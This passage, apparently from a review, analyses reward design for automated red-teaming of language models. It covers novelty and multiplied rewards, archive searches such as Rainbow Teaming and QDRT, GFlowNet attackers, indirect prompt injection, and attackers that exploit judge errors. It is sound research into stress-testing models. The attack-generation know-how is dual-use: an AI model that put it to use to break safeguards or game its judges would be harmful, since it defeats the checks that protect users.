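| Prompt | Success | Novelty | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attack | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
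| New attack | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| Unusual harmless prompt | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ordinary harmless prompt | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both rules rank the new attack first, but harmless prompts can earn nearly as much as the repeated attack under the sum and earn nothing under the product. If the target is more robust and each attack works only a ninth as often, the repeated attack earns 0.2 under the sum, the new attack 0.84 and the unusual harmless prompt still 0.9, so the harmless prompt ranks first. Under the product, both attacks earn a ninth of what they did before, and the ranking stays the same. Multiplying the novelty reward by a constant doesn't change the product's ranking either, so there is no weight to retune for each target.

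The product also requires the same prompt to be both novel and successful. An attacker that alternates between the repeated attack and the unusual harmless prompt averages 0.95 under the sum. Under the product it averages 0.045, half of what it would get by repeating the attack.

The weakness appears before the first success, when the attacker can learn only from the last two rows. The sum favours the unusual prompt, whether or not it leads towards a working attack. The product gives both prompts zero, so the attacker learns nothing. With GRPO and a judge that marks only success or failure, the product gives no update for a group of failures. This avoids cancelling the novelty weight but also stops the search. At the 0.17% success rate of Lee and colleagues' starting attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat, about 97% of groups of 16 would contain no success. A graded judge would give the attacker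 something to learn from, but when all the scores are close to zero, the differences between them may be mostly noise.

### Separate goals and several attempts

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI use a multiplied reward as part of a larger system. They used attackers the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger target than those in the other studies, though old by 2026 standards.

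The method gets most of its variety from goals prepared before training. A language model writes thousands of different goals, or extracts them from an existing dataset, and writes a yes-or-no question for each one. During training, the attacker receives a goal and an example prompt. Another language model then answers the goal's question about the target's response, and its probability of answering yes is the attacker's score. An attack that produces a different kind of harm scores poorly, so the attacker should not be able to succeed at every goal with the same prompt.

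The attacker makes five attempts at each goal and learns after each one whether it worked and whether it was too similar to earlier attempts. From the second attempt on, the attacker earns more the more its attempt differs from the most similar earlier one. Beutel and colleagues noticed that attackers tended to reuse one format with different subjects, so they restrict which differences earn reward. They remove from each attack's embedding the directions spanned by the embeddings of the batch's example prompts, and what remains should mostly reflect style and tactics.

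For example, suppose the first two numbers in an embedding describe the subject and the third describes the style. One attack is (0.8, 0, 0.6), and another in the same style on a different subject is (0, 0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.36, so the second attack would have a novelty of 0.64. Removing the first two numbers raises the similarity to 1 and reduces the novelty to zero, so changing the subject, which is the easiest way to write something new, no longer increases the novelty reward.

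The final reward multiplies factors for attack success, difference from earlier attempts and length. For the first attempt, similarity to the example prompt replaces difference from earlier attempts. Beutel and colleagues found that multiplying was the best way to keep the attacker from neglecting any one factor. They also warn that training suffers when a factor is too close to zero, so they keep the length penalty between 0.5 and 1.

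For attacks on the target's safety rules, the researchers compared the system with CRT, using Hong and colleagues' weights but calculating CRT's novelty rewards against the last ten batches instead of the whole history. A moderation classifier judged success, and each figure is an average over ten attempts per goal. The researchers trained three versions of each attacker except the untrained one.

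| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one example prompt | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% ± 5 |
| CRT | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% ± 42 |
| Goals and similarity to the example | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% ± 5 |
| Several attempts, any difference counts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% ± 9 |
| Several attempts, only style counts | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% ± 13 |

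All three versions of the new system had higher average success and diversity than CRT. CRT's success also varied widely across its three runs, with a mean of 69% and a standard deviation of 42 points, so at least one run must have had a success rate of about 21% or lower. That could be partial novelty dominance, but Beutel and colleagues don't report that run's diversity. They report that CRT succeeded often on the first attempt and less often afterwards. CRT had not trained on repeated attempts, which might explain the drop, although the success-only attacker had not trained on them either and still averaged 96%.

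Their own system has a weakness that the table doesn't show. When they used the yes-or-no questions to measure success, the single-attempt attacker succeeded only 15% of the time, the two multi-attempt attackers 3%, and CRT 1%. The new attackers therefore mostly wrote whatever triggered the moderation classifier, regardless of their goals.

The likely reason is that, for this task, the success factor in the multiplied reward was the average of the moderation score and the score for the goal. An attack that fully satisfied the classifier but ignored the goal could still earn half of the maximum, so the attacker could neglect the goal, which was harder to meet. Multiplying the two scores, which Beutel and colleagues mention as an alternative, would have prevented this but made rewards much rarer. Their ablation runs, with one run per configuration, are consistent with this explanation. The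 goal questions alone hardly improved diversity, and most of the gain came from staying close to the varied example prompts.

The goals worked better in a second task, indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output to make the target do something the user didn't ask for. No general classifier can recognise all such failures, so the yes-or-no questions were the only measure of success. The success rate rose from 2% without training to 32% with single attempts and 42% with several, or 35% when the diversity reward counted only style. Restricting the diversity reward in this way raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62, though the 0.50 has an error of 0.14. CRT was left out of this comparison because it needs a general classifier.

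### Making old attacks stop paying

Another way to prevent repetition is to stop rewarding old successes, without adding a reward for novelty. *Defender*, a technique from *Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025), blocks the reward for prompts the attacker has already discovered. A new harmless prompt earns nothing from this rule, so novelty can't dominate the reward. The paper reports that its techniques made existing reinforcement-learning attackers more effective and more diverse.

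The effect of such a rule depends on what counts as the same prompt. If only exact copies lose their reward, the attacker can change one word and keep earning it. If similar prompts lose it too, the designer has to set a similarity threshold, and a strict one may block attacks that exploit a different fault with similar wording. Like a multiplied reward, the rule also doesn't help the attacker find its first success. A second technique in the same paper, *Teamplay*, trains two attackers together and adds the KL divergence between them to the reward. This brings back the older risk, since an attacker can differ from its partner by writing prompts that fail.

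*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) periodically trains the target to refuse the successful prompts collected so far. If the training generalises, close variations stop working as well, and the attacker has to look for a different fault. Which attacks count as similar therefore depends on how the target generalises. The method then resets the attacker to its starting point and empties its store of past prompts, but keeps the successful attacks from every round in a separate collection.

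This method resets the attacker before each round, whereas in the co-training that Tava studied, the attacker kept what it had learned between rounds. Training the target as well delayed the narrowing of Tava's attacks but did not stop it. With the reset, each round starts with an attacker that has not yet specialised and a target that resists the attackers' earlier specialities.

Yun and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B as the attacker and four small targets from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. They added their method to GFlowNet training and compared it with GFlowNet training against a fixed target. They then trained a defended target on each method's attacks and tested it against the other method's attacks. The new method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the target defended with the old method's prompts, while the old method's attacks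 succeeded 0.07% of the time against the target defended with the new method's prompts. These rates come from different attackers and different targets, although the abstract presents them as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%. They show that the new collection covered nearly everything in the old one and a good deal more. The new method required only about 6% more computation.

The same experiments include PPO + Novelty, which had failed completely against Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat in Lee and colleagues' study. Before defensive training, the four targets resisted an average of 39.6% of attacks from the various methods. After training on PPO + Novelty's prompts, they resisted 82.9%, compared with 81.5% for REINFORCE, which trains the attacker for success alone. The difference is well within the error, so the novelty rewards brought no measurable benefit. But the procedure collects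 only prompts that score above a threshold, so PPO + Novelty must have found working attacks here. These targets were fairly easy to attack, which again fits the prediction that novelty rewards do least harm where success is common.

Retraining the target requires access to its weights, which an outside tester of a commercial model usually lacks. It also changes the target each round, so a late attack may exploit a fault that the retraining introduced, and a tester would have to rerun the attack on the original model to check. If the target learns to refuse almost everything, later attackers face the same shortage of successes that made the safety-trained models difficult to attack.

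## Trials of archives and filtered collections of attacks

Most of these remedies still balance success against variety within the attacker's reward. Storing attacks can separate the two. An archive sorts attacks by type and keeps the most successful one of each type. A filtered collection keeps every attack that passes a test, and a new attacker then learns from these attacks.

### How a grid archive works

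Most archives for red-teaming use MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search method that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer first chooses a few features, such as the type of harm and the style of the request. Each combination of features is one cell of a grid. For every cell z, the search looks for

$$\max_{x\,:\,d(x)=z} f(x)$$

where d(x) is the cell that prompt x belongs to and f(x) is its quality, meaning how harmful the target's response is. Variety comes from searching every cell, and only success counts within a cell.

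*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to language models. Its search picks a stored attack at random and separately picks a destination cell, strongly favoring cells whose current attacks are weak. A language model rewrites the stored attack to fit the destination, changing first the type of harm and then the style. A judge compares the target's answer to the new prompt with its answer to the prompt already in the destination cell. The cell then holds whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer. The search doesn't train any model, so all its progress is in the archive.

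Suppose a small archive looks like this after some searching, with each number giving the judge's score for the attack in that cell:

| | Role play | Slang | Hypothetical story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Hacking | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Hate speech | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

*Coverage*, the share of cells that hold an attack, is 100%. But only two of the nine attacks succeed if success requires a score above 0.5.

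Suppose the search picks the fraud attack in the first column and rewrites it as a role-play request about hacking. If the new prompt scores 0.60, it replaces the one that scored 0.20, and the archive gains a third working attack. If it scores 0.15, the search discards it.

Novelty doesn't help an unusual harmless prompt win a place in this archive. If the prompt had a judge's score of 0.01, an added novelty reward could lift it above the weaker attacks, but without that reward it loses in all nine cells. It could take an empty cell, but only until a prompt with a higher score arrived.

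However, local competition sets no minimum score, because an attack only has to beat the current occupant of its cell. The hate-speech attack that scored 0.03 will stay until another one scores higher, and if the target resists every attack of that type, even the best one will be a failure.

Adding up the scores doesn't solve this. The total, called the QD-Score, is 2.40 for this archive, but an archive with a score of 0.27 in every cell would total 2.43 and have no working attacks. A tester therefore needs to know how many cells hold working attacks.

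### Rainbow Teaming's results

Samvelyan and colleagues used a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. Llama 2 70B rewrote the prompts and compared the answers. After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4, which was not used in the search, judged about 92% of the stored attacks successful against Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rate was 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and at least 90% against the larger versions of Llama 2. All these targets are old by 2026 standards, but they include the two Llama models against which CRT had lost much of its success.

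The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because CRT's success rate covers every prompt generated during training, while Rainbow Teaming's covers only the 100 left in its final grid. At 16 or 32 prompts per iteration, a Rainbow Teaming run generates between 32,000 and 64,000 candidates. Even if only 1% of them worked, there would be enough to fill the grid, provided they were spread across the cells.

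Samvelyan and colleagues made Llama-2-7b-chat harder to attack by giving it an instruction that emphasised safety. GPT-4 then classified only 51% of the stored attacks as successful. If coverage of the grid was complete, as it was in the main runs, about half of the cells held attacks that failed.

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the method to find trivia questions that Llama-2-7b-chat answers wrongly. They deliberately kept some failed questions in this archive to rewrite later. A successful question scored 1, and a failed one could fill an empty cell with a score of 0.1. The search filled 97% of the cells, with a mean score of 0.91, while a baseline that wrote every question from scratch filled 90%, with a mean of 0.79. If these means cover only the filled cells, about 87% of all cells held a successful question in the search's archive and 69% in the baseline's, a gap of 18 percentage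 points, compared with 7 for coverage.

Two further comparisons, both on safety attacks against Llama-2-7b-chat, suggest that the stored attacks help the search succeed. A baseline that ignored the archive and wrote each attack from scratch was less successful than the full method, and so was one that rewrote attacks only within their own cells. An attack that works in one cell therefore seems to be a good starting point for a new type of attack in another.

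But the grid alone didn't keep the attacks varied. Risk categories overlap, so the same request might fit under both fraud and cybercrime, and one effective prompt can spread to many cells with small changes. Samvelyan and colleagues added a filter that discards a rewritten prompt if its wording is too close to the original, which removed about 24% of the rewrites. With the filter, the archive had a success rate of 92% and a SelfBLEU of 0.42 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Without it, success rose to 99%, but SelfBLEU nearly doubled to 0.79. These are averages over three runs in which only the filter changed, so they are good evidence that a full archive can still come close to mode collapse. The filter compares only the wording of a prompt and its immediate parent, so the same idea can still occupy several cells.

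The high success rates also depend on how broad the categories are. Samvelyan and colleagues used the same attack styles to write 1,000 prompts for 100 specific harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Only eight prompts, covering seven requests, succeeded according to the benchmark's own classifier, even though each prompt had four chances to draw a harmful response. According to Llama Guard, 66 succeeded, covering 41 requests. PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises an attack on one goal, did worse with the same prompt-writing model, with one success according to the benchmark's classifier and 14 according to Llama Guard.

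### Training attackers for different cells

Rainbow Teaming produces a fixed set of prompts. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT; Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combines a grid with trained attackers, which can write more prompts after training ends. The grid has 154 cells, one for each pairing of 14 types of harm with 11 attack styles. Four attackers based on GPT-2 divide the styles among them.

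At each training step, an attacker receives a type of harm c and a style s, and its reward for a prompt x is

$$R_{c,s}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[p(c|x,y)\,p(s|x)\,R(y)\right]$$

Here R(y) is the judge's score for the target's response, and the two probabilities are classifiers' estimates that the attack has the right type and style. An attack that scores 0.9 for harm, 0.9 for type and 0.8 for style gets a reward of 0.65. If the attacker reuses it when asked for a different style, and the style score drops to 0.05, the reward drops to 0.04.

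Like the multiplied rewards described earlier, this reward is almost zero for harmless prompts. But here the variety comes from the changing assignments, so the attacker gains nothing from odd wording unless the requested style calls for it.

QDRT also keeps a separate store of prompts for each cell. When a store is full, a new prompt can enter only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring one. About half of the training steps reuse stored prompts, so rare successes continue to influence the attackers. Every 400 steps, the method reassigns the styles, giving each attacker in turn the remaining style it writes most often.

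Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, running each trained method five times. They sorted all the prompts into the same grid and kept the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. The Gemma-2-9B results show how breadth and success can differ. The last column gives the approximate average, which is the QD-Score divided by the number of filled cells.

| Source of the attacks | Coverage | QD-Score | Average score per filled cell |
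|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 12% | 2.2 | 0.12 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 53.2 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning on examples labelled by cell | 83% | 66.3 | 0.52 |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 63.9 | 0.72 |
| GFlowNet | 75% | 77.0 | 0.67 |
| QDRT | 98% | 93.9 | 0.62 |

QDRT filled nearly every cell, but its attacks were weaker on average than those from REINFORCE and GFlowNet training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the three averages were almost equal, and on Qwen2.5-7B, QDRT had the highest. Most of its advantage therefore comes from reaching more cells.

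Coverage in this study counts every filled cell, whether or not the attack worked, so QDRT's 98% can include cells with only failed attacks. If most scores were close to 0 or 1, an average score of 0.62 would mean that about six in ten filled cells held a working attack. The public datasets filled 12% of the cells with prompts that mostly failed. Even REINFORCE, which has no reward for variety, filled 58%, because a single stray prompt is enough to fill a cell.

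Rainbow Teaming filled only 66% of this grid, and 40% on Llama-3.1-8B. One reason may be how each study assigns prompts to cells. Samvelyan and colleagues put a rewritten prompt in the cell it was meant for, without checking that its style had changed as instructed. In the QDRT comparison, classifiers assigned each prompt to a cell, so rewrites that missed their intended cells would leave gaps. But the starting prompts and the grid also differed between the studies.

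The classifiers could be wrong too. To check GPT-4.1's labels for attack style, Wang and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, label the attacks again. QDRT's score fell by 2% to 10% across the three targets but was still the highest on each.

In ablations on smaller targets, training several attackers worked better than training one with REINFORCE or GFlowNet. Adding the separate stores improved results further, and rewarding each attacker for its assigned cell improved them again. Against Gemma-2-9B, raising the number of attackers from two to eight increased the QD-Score from 91.3 to 99.6. Neither this study nor *Rainbow Teaming* compared its method with CRT, so neither shows whether an archive would beat a well-tuned novelty reward.

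### Evolutionary searches from 2026

Two studies from 2026 give clearer examples of archives with many types of attack but few successes. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) used MAP-Elites with six attack strategies, six text encodings and six prompt-length ranges. The search built prompts from templates and tried about 900 on most targets. Across the four targets, it filled 36 of the 216 cells.

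A simple judge searched the responses for refusal phrases. It gave 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous answer and at least 0.8 for compliance. The highest score was 1.0 on Devstral-small-2, a small open coding model, and 0.8 on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 0.4, so none of the filled cells for Claude held an attack that had made it comply.

The Claude run also shows how local competition can stall. The best attack of every strategy scored 0.4, so no strategy looked more promising than another. A new prompt replaces the occupant only if it scores higher. With only three or four possible scores, small improvements leave the score unchanged. More generations would not help unless one of them produced a clear success.

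Mitra did not compare the method with any alternative, so the study can't show that the archive helped. A manual check of 50 responses found that the judge had misclassified about 12%, mostly by labelling ambiguous answers as refusals. Every prompt also contained the same generic placeholder request, so a model could comply without giving a harmful answer.

In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) grouped similar prompts into "species" instead of using a grid. Their search uses these groups to decide which prompts to rewrite or combine next. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both wrote the prompts and was the target, and OpenAI's moderation service scored the responses.

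The researchers tried two measures of similarity between prompts, embedding distance and a model's estimate of whether each prompt logically implies the other (entailment). They combined each measure with two ways of grouping prompts into species. The first puts a prompt in a species if it is close enough to the species' best member. The second links neighbours in chains, so A and C can end up together because both are close to B, even if they are far from each other.

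Each version ran ten times from the same 50 starting prompts, with 2,000 prompts per run. The table gives medians across runs.

| Version | Species | Species whose best prompt scored at least 0.8 | Average score of the 50 best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, best member | 89 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, chains | 55 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Entailment, best member | 60.5 | 2 | 0.63 |
| Entailment, chains | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
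| No species | – | – | 0.60 |

The version with the most species had 89, but only two of them contained a high-scoring attack. The version with two species did as well on the 50 best prompts as any other. In that version, chains had joined prompts on unrelated subjects, and one species usually held more than 99% of the grouped prompts. The number of species is therefore a poor measure of how many kinds of attack work.

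The differences in success are uncertain. For both similarity measures, the 95% interval for the difference between the two grouping methods includes zero. All four versions with species scored higher than the one without, but Shelar and Desell give no interval for that comparison. In every version, the 50 best prompts became more alike during the search.

A tester who looked only at the top scores would have rated the embedding and entailment versions equally, but the topics of their successful prompts differed more clearly. With embeddings and chains, the ten runs produced 21 species whose best prompt scored at least 0.9, covering 20 topics. With entailment and chains, 70 ungrouped prompts scored that high, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 came from a single starting prompt.

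### Choosing the cells and relying on the judge

A grid can only preserve the kinds of variety its designer thought of. Samvelyan and colleagues list their fixed categories as a limitation. If two attacks exploit different faults but belong to the same cell, the grid keeps only the higher-scoring one. A finer grid would separate them, but each cell would get fewer attempts. Storing several prompts per cell, as QDRT does during training, reduces this loss but does not guarantee that the stored prompts differ.

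Grouping prompts by similarity requires no list of categories, but the designer still has to decide how similar two prompts must be to belong together. Shelar and Desell applied chain grouping to the same 3,139 prompts with different cut-offs for embedding distance. A cut-off of 0.10 gave 167 groups, or species, 0.20 gave 20, and 0.30 put every prompt in one. The number of attack types in an archive therefore depends partly on such settings.

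Archives also magnify the judge's mistakes, because they keep the highest-scoring of many attempts. After the similarity filter, a Rainbow Teaming run tests at least 240 prompts per cell on average. If no attack in a cell really works, but the judge wrongly gives 1% of harmless answers a top score, the chance of at least one false alarm in 240 independent attempts is about 91%. Once a false alarm has the maximum score, no real attack can replace it by scoring higher.

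Samvelyan and colleagues saw a related problem when they replaced their judge, which compared answers directly, with Llama Guard's numerical score. Llama Guard then rated the stored attacks as more successful, but GPT-4 rated them as less successful, which suggests that the search had exploited errors in the score. The archive also stopped changing once most of its attacks had the maximum score. With the original judge, the search kept replacing attacks even after it had filled the archive's cells with successful ones.

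Comparing answers takes more compute. Each iteration needs four calls to the judge, two to the model that rewrites prompts and one to the target. A full run therefore needs 14,000 batches of calls, which typically took about two days on a large cluster. Testing a finished archive on another model would require only the calls to the target.

### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

A filtered collection doesn't need categories, but it does need a varied supply of attacks. Lee and colleagues get theirs by training the attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. A GFlowNet aims to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

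$$\pi(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} R(x')$$

Two attacks with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 should therefore appear in a ratio of three to two, however long training continues.

A common training rule, called trajectory balance, reduces the squared difference

$$\big(\log Z + \log \pi(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2$$

for each prompt in a batch. There are far too many possible prompts to calculate Z directly, so training usually estimates it while adjusting the attacker. Suppose Z is 118 and an attack has a reward of 0.9. Its proper share is 0.9/118, or about 0.8% of prompts. If the attacker writes it 5% of the time, training makes it less probable even though it works. This limits repetition without any novelty reward, so a harmless prompt can't gain from being unusual.

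Harmless prompts can still make up most of the attacker's output because there are so many of them. Z would be 118 if there were 20 working attacks with rewards of 0.9 and 10,000 harmless prompts with rewards of 0.01. The attacks add 18 to Z and the harmless prompts add 100, so even a perfectly trained attacker would succeed only 15% of the time. Making the reward fall more steeply for failures would raise this figure, but it would also make the attacker concentrate on the highest-scoring attacks, as Lee and colleagues found when they varied the temperature.

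Estimating Z also causes problems. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) write in *Stable-GFlowNet* that GFlowNet training is unstable and prone to mode collapse, and that unreliable rewards make the collapse worse. The logarithm in the training rule may be one reason. If the judge's score for a harmless answer varies between 0.001 and 0.01, the prompt's proper share varies tenfold, although both scores mean the attack failed.

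Kwon and colleagues avoid estimating Z by comparing prompts in pairs. For two prompts a and b, the proportional rule requires

$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \log\frac{R(a)}{R(b)}$$

and Z cancels. Their method also masks noisy rewards and discourages gibberish. They report that it makes training more stable and produces attacks that are both more successful and more diverse, while keeping the same optimal attacker.

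### Keeping only the attacks that worked

Lee and colleagues add a second stage to remove failed prompts: they collect the prompts from GFlowNet training that pass their thresholds for harmfulness and naturalness, then train an attacker to imitate them. In the example, a sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about 1,500 attacks, or roughly 76 copies of each of the 20. A harmfulness threshold of 0.7 would remove all the harmless prompts, and an attacker trained on the rest would succeed nearly every time while still using all 20 attacks. The second stage also greatly raised attack success in Lee and colleagues' experiment on Gemma-2b-it.

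Imitation preserves variety at this stage because training makes each collected prompt more probable, whether it scored 0.75 or 0.95, so an attack with a slightly higher score doesn't gradually displace the others. Although filtering can restore attack success, it can't recover variety that the first stage has lost. Repeated prompts count more often in training, so if the first stage has collapsed onto one attack, thousands of near-copies will pass the filter and the new attacker will learn to write them.

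The first stage therefore has its own protection against repetition. It reuses prompts from a store. According to Wang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues add a prompt to this store only if its wording and embedding aren't too close to those of the prompts already there. When the store is full, a new prompt replaces the lowest-scoring one. Wang and colleagues object that two prompts can be far apart on these measures and still use the same kind of attack, and that a good distance threshold is hard to choose. For this reason, QDRT sorts its stored prompts by type and style.

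### Where the first successes come from

Filtering also needs some successful attacks to start from. Lee and colleagues' starting attacker already had a few against Llama-2-7b-chat, and GFlowNet training built on them. If only one prompt in a million had worked, a run of 100,000 prompts would have had less than a 10% chance of finding any. If it found none, the collection would be empty, as it was for PPO + Novelty, and lowering the threshold would only fill it with failed attacks.

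The starting attacker had its few successes because it had first learned from harmful prompts in public datasets. *DiveR-CT* criticizes this kind of reliance on seed data. A tester must have suitable examples before the search begins, and an attacker trained on them may stay close to known kinds of attack.

Later results partly support this objection. Wang and colleagues found that when they started QDRT from public datasets, the poor quality of those prompts limited the final attacks. Before their main experiments, they used PAIR to improve the starting data, which raised its QD-Score on Llama-3.1-8B from 6.6 to 29.6. The 34 high-scoring prompts that Shelar and Desell traced to one starting prompt are further evidence that seeds can strongly shape a collection.

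Archives can begin without seed attacks. In Rainbow Teaming's safety experiments, a language model wrote the first prompts from the list of risk categories, and the search gradually replaced those that failed. This was possible partly because Llama 2 70B could already follow detailed instructions, unlike the small GPT-2 models that Lee and colleagues trained. Samvelyan and colleagues also gave Llama 2 70B handwritten examples of each attack style, so their search still started from attacks people already knew.

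## Checks with second judges, other targets and safety training

Most of the success rates reported so far come from the same judge that provided the attacker's reward, and some of the diversity scores come from measures the attacker trained on. An attacker can raise either number by exploiting a flaw in the measure. This is harder with a second judge, a different target or a target retrained on the attacker's attacks, because none of these were used to train the attacker.

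### False alarms when attacks rarely work

A judge can miss harmful answers and can flag harmless ones. Let p be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of these that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags. The measured success rate is then

$$\hat{p} = sp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful answers and flags 5% of harmless ones. If half of the attacks really work, the measured rate is 42.5%, slightly below the true rate. If only 2% work, the measured rate is 6.5%, and three quarters of the counted successes are false alarms. False alarms therefore matter most when an attacker rarely succeeds, as in suspected cases of novelty dominance.

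Judge errors might account for the 196 successes that Hong and colleagues counted for CRT against Llama-2-7b-chat. If the run produced 40,000 prompts, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 200 would have counted about 200 successes even if no attack had worked.

The published examples suggest that many of the 196 were false alarms. In one, the attacker asked how to tell whether a pet cat was a good friend. The target politely replied that cats can't be friends with humans, and the judge scored this answer 98.7% for toxicity. Hong and colleagues print 14 different prompts from this run, with scores from 51% to 99%. In ten, the target replies that the question makes no sense or is not factually coherent. Many of the answers are absurd, and one could be called demeaning because it denies that a Chinese cook has a personal life, but the others are not hateful.

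The wording probably comes from the target's instructions, which were to explain why whenever a question made no sense. The attacker seems to have learned to elicit such corrections with slightly odd questions. The judge had learned to recognise subtle hate speech, so it may have classified a sentence about what cats or children cannot do as an insult to a group of people.

Meta's 0% toxicity rate for this model came from the same classifier. A judge can therefore be reliable on ordinary prompts and still fail during red-teaming, because the attacker searches for prompts that raise f.

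Hong and colleagues chose which examples to print, so these examples don't show how many of the 196 successes were real. They also don't show that CRT's successes against other language models were false, since those experiments used a different classifier.

Hong and colleagues also had 16 people, made up of themselves and their coworkers, attack the same target for five minutes each. None of their 100 prompts drew an answer that scored above 50%, which the researchers take as a sign that automated red-teaming is strong. But at CRT's success rate of about 0.5%, 100 prompts would include no successes 61% of the time, so the test was too small to show that CRT did better than people.

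For Dolly-v2-7B, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 label 3,000 answers from each method as toxic or not and compared its labels with those of the classifier used in training.

| | Classifier: not toxic | Classifier: toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: not toxic | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4: toxic | 3.6% | 23.6% |

The two judges agreed on about 76% of the answers. However, GPT-4 confirmed only 53% of the answers that the classifier had called toxic, although its instructions defined toxic text very broadly. Hong and colleagues report a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.94, but these figures match the table only if they describe the harmless answers and the judges' roles are swapped. If the table's labels are wrong instead, the share that GPT-4 confirmed is 87%, not 53%. Either way, a good part of CRT's success on Dolly seems to be real, though the comparison pools all the methods, with no separate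 figure for CRT.

### Judges that took no part in training

*DiveR-CT* rescored the prompts from its runs against GPT2-alpaca with a classifier that the attackers had not trained on. The success-only attacker's success rate fell sharply, and by more than any other attacker's. Among attackers with similar success rates under the original classifier, the constrained attacker always did better than CRT under the new one. The drop was largest for the attackers with the highest original success rates. In the group with the lowest original rates, the new classifier counted more successes than the original one.

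This fits *DiveR-CT*'s argument about exploiting the judge's mistakes, but mode collapse may have made the drop larger. Suppose a second judge accepts 70% of the distinct attacks the first judge accepted. An attacker with hundreds of distinct attacks will keep about 70% of its successes, but one that repeats a single attack will keep nearly all or nearly none. With only three runs, the success-only attacker's result may have depended on how the second judge classified about three prompts.

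It is also unclear which classifier was the second judge. The main text names a model built to detect hate speech in Danish, which would be a strange choice for English prompts, while the appendix names one for English. If the main text is right, the rescoring is weak evidence of whether the attacks worked.

A more capable judge can have its own weaknesses. In another experiment, *DiveR-CT* trained its attackers with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. The constrained attacker then wrote requests about breaking into computer systems, which it had not done with the original judge. In one example, it asked for the password to an invented account, and the target replied with the digits in order. Llama Guard 2 scored this as 99% unsafe. The target complied with a bad request, but nobody could use its answer to do harm, so whether this counts as a success depends on what the tester is looking for.

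*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* separates training from testing more carefully. For goals used in training, the final judge was Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model than the training judges. This check is only partly independent, because Qwen3-235B-A22B also generated the yes-or-no questions used in both the training reward and the final test. For new goals, the paper measured success with garak's detectors, which were not part of the training reward.

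Those detectors still make errors in both directions. With the invented error rates used earlier, the two kinds of error cancel out only when the true success rate is 20%. The detector reports too many successes below that rate and too few above it. Comparisons between attackers are safer, because if the error rates are the same for both, the measured gap is 75% of the real one and the better attacker still scores higher. Detector errors therefore do not necessarily overturn the finding that the diversity reward raised success on new goals in one configuration, but they could if the reward led the attacker to prompts whose answers the detectors misjudge more often.

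### Which prompts a diversity score covers

A diversity score can mislead even when the judge is perfect. This is true whether the score covers all of an attacker's prompts, as in the work of Lee and colleagues, or only the successful ones, as in CRT and *DiveR-CT*. Suppose four attackers write ten prompts each. Identical prompts have a distance of zero, and any two different prompts have a distance of 0.8.

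| Attacker | Success rate | Mean distance, all prompts | Mean distance, successes only | Distinct successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different prompts, none works | 0% | 0.80 | undefined | 0 |
| Ten different prompts, two work | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2 |
| One working prompt written twice, eight different failures | 20% | 0.78 | 0 | 1 |
| Four working prompts written twice each, two different failures | 80% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 4 |

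The score over all prompts is highest when no prompt succeeds or only two do, because variety among failed prompts raises it as much as variety among successful ones.

Counting only successes removes the failures from the score but makes it unstable when there are few successes. The score depends on one pair of prompts when there are two successes, and on 28 pairs when there are eight. The second and third attackers differ in only one prompt, but they score 0.80 and 0. If the last attacker replaced one of its successful prompts with a third copy of another, its score would fall only from 0.69 to 0.66.

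Averaging over many random samples of 100 successes, as Hong and colleagues do, cannot make up for a small number of successes. If a run has only 196, each sample contains more than half of them, so the samples overlap heavily and the average looks steady. Another training run might still have found quite different attacks.

The last column, which is easier to interpret, shows that the fourth attacker found the most ways to break the target, although the second scores higher on both kinds of diversity. This suggests that studies should report the number of distinct successes alongside the success rate and the diversity score. This recommendation is an inference from the arithmetic, not an established convention.

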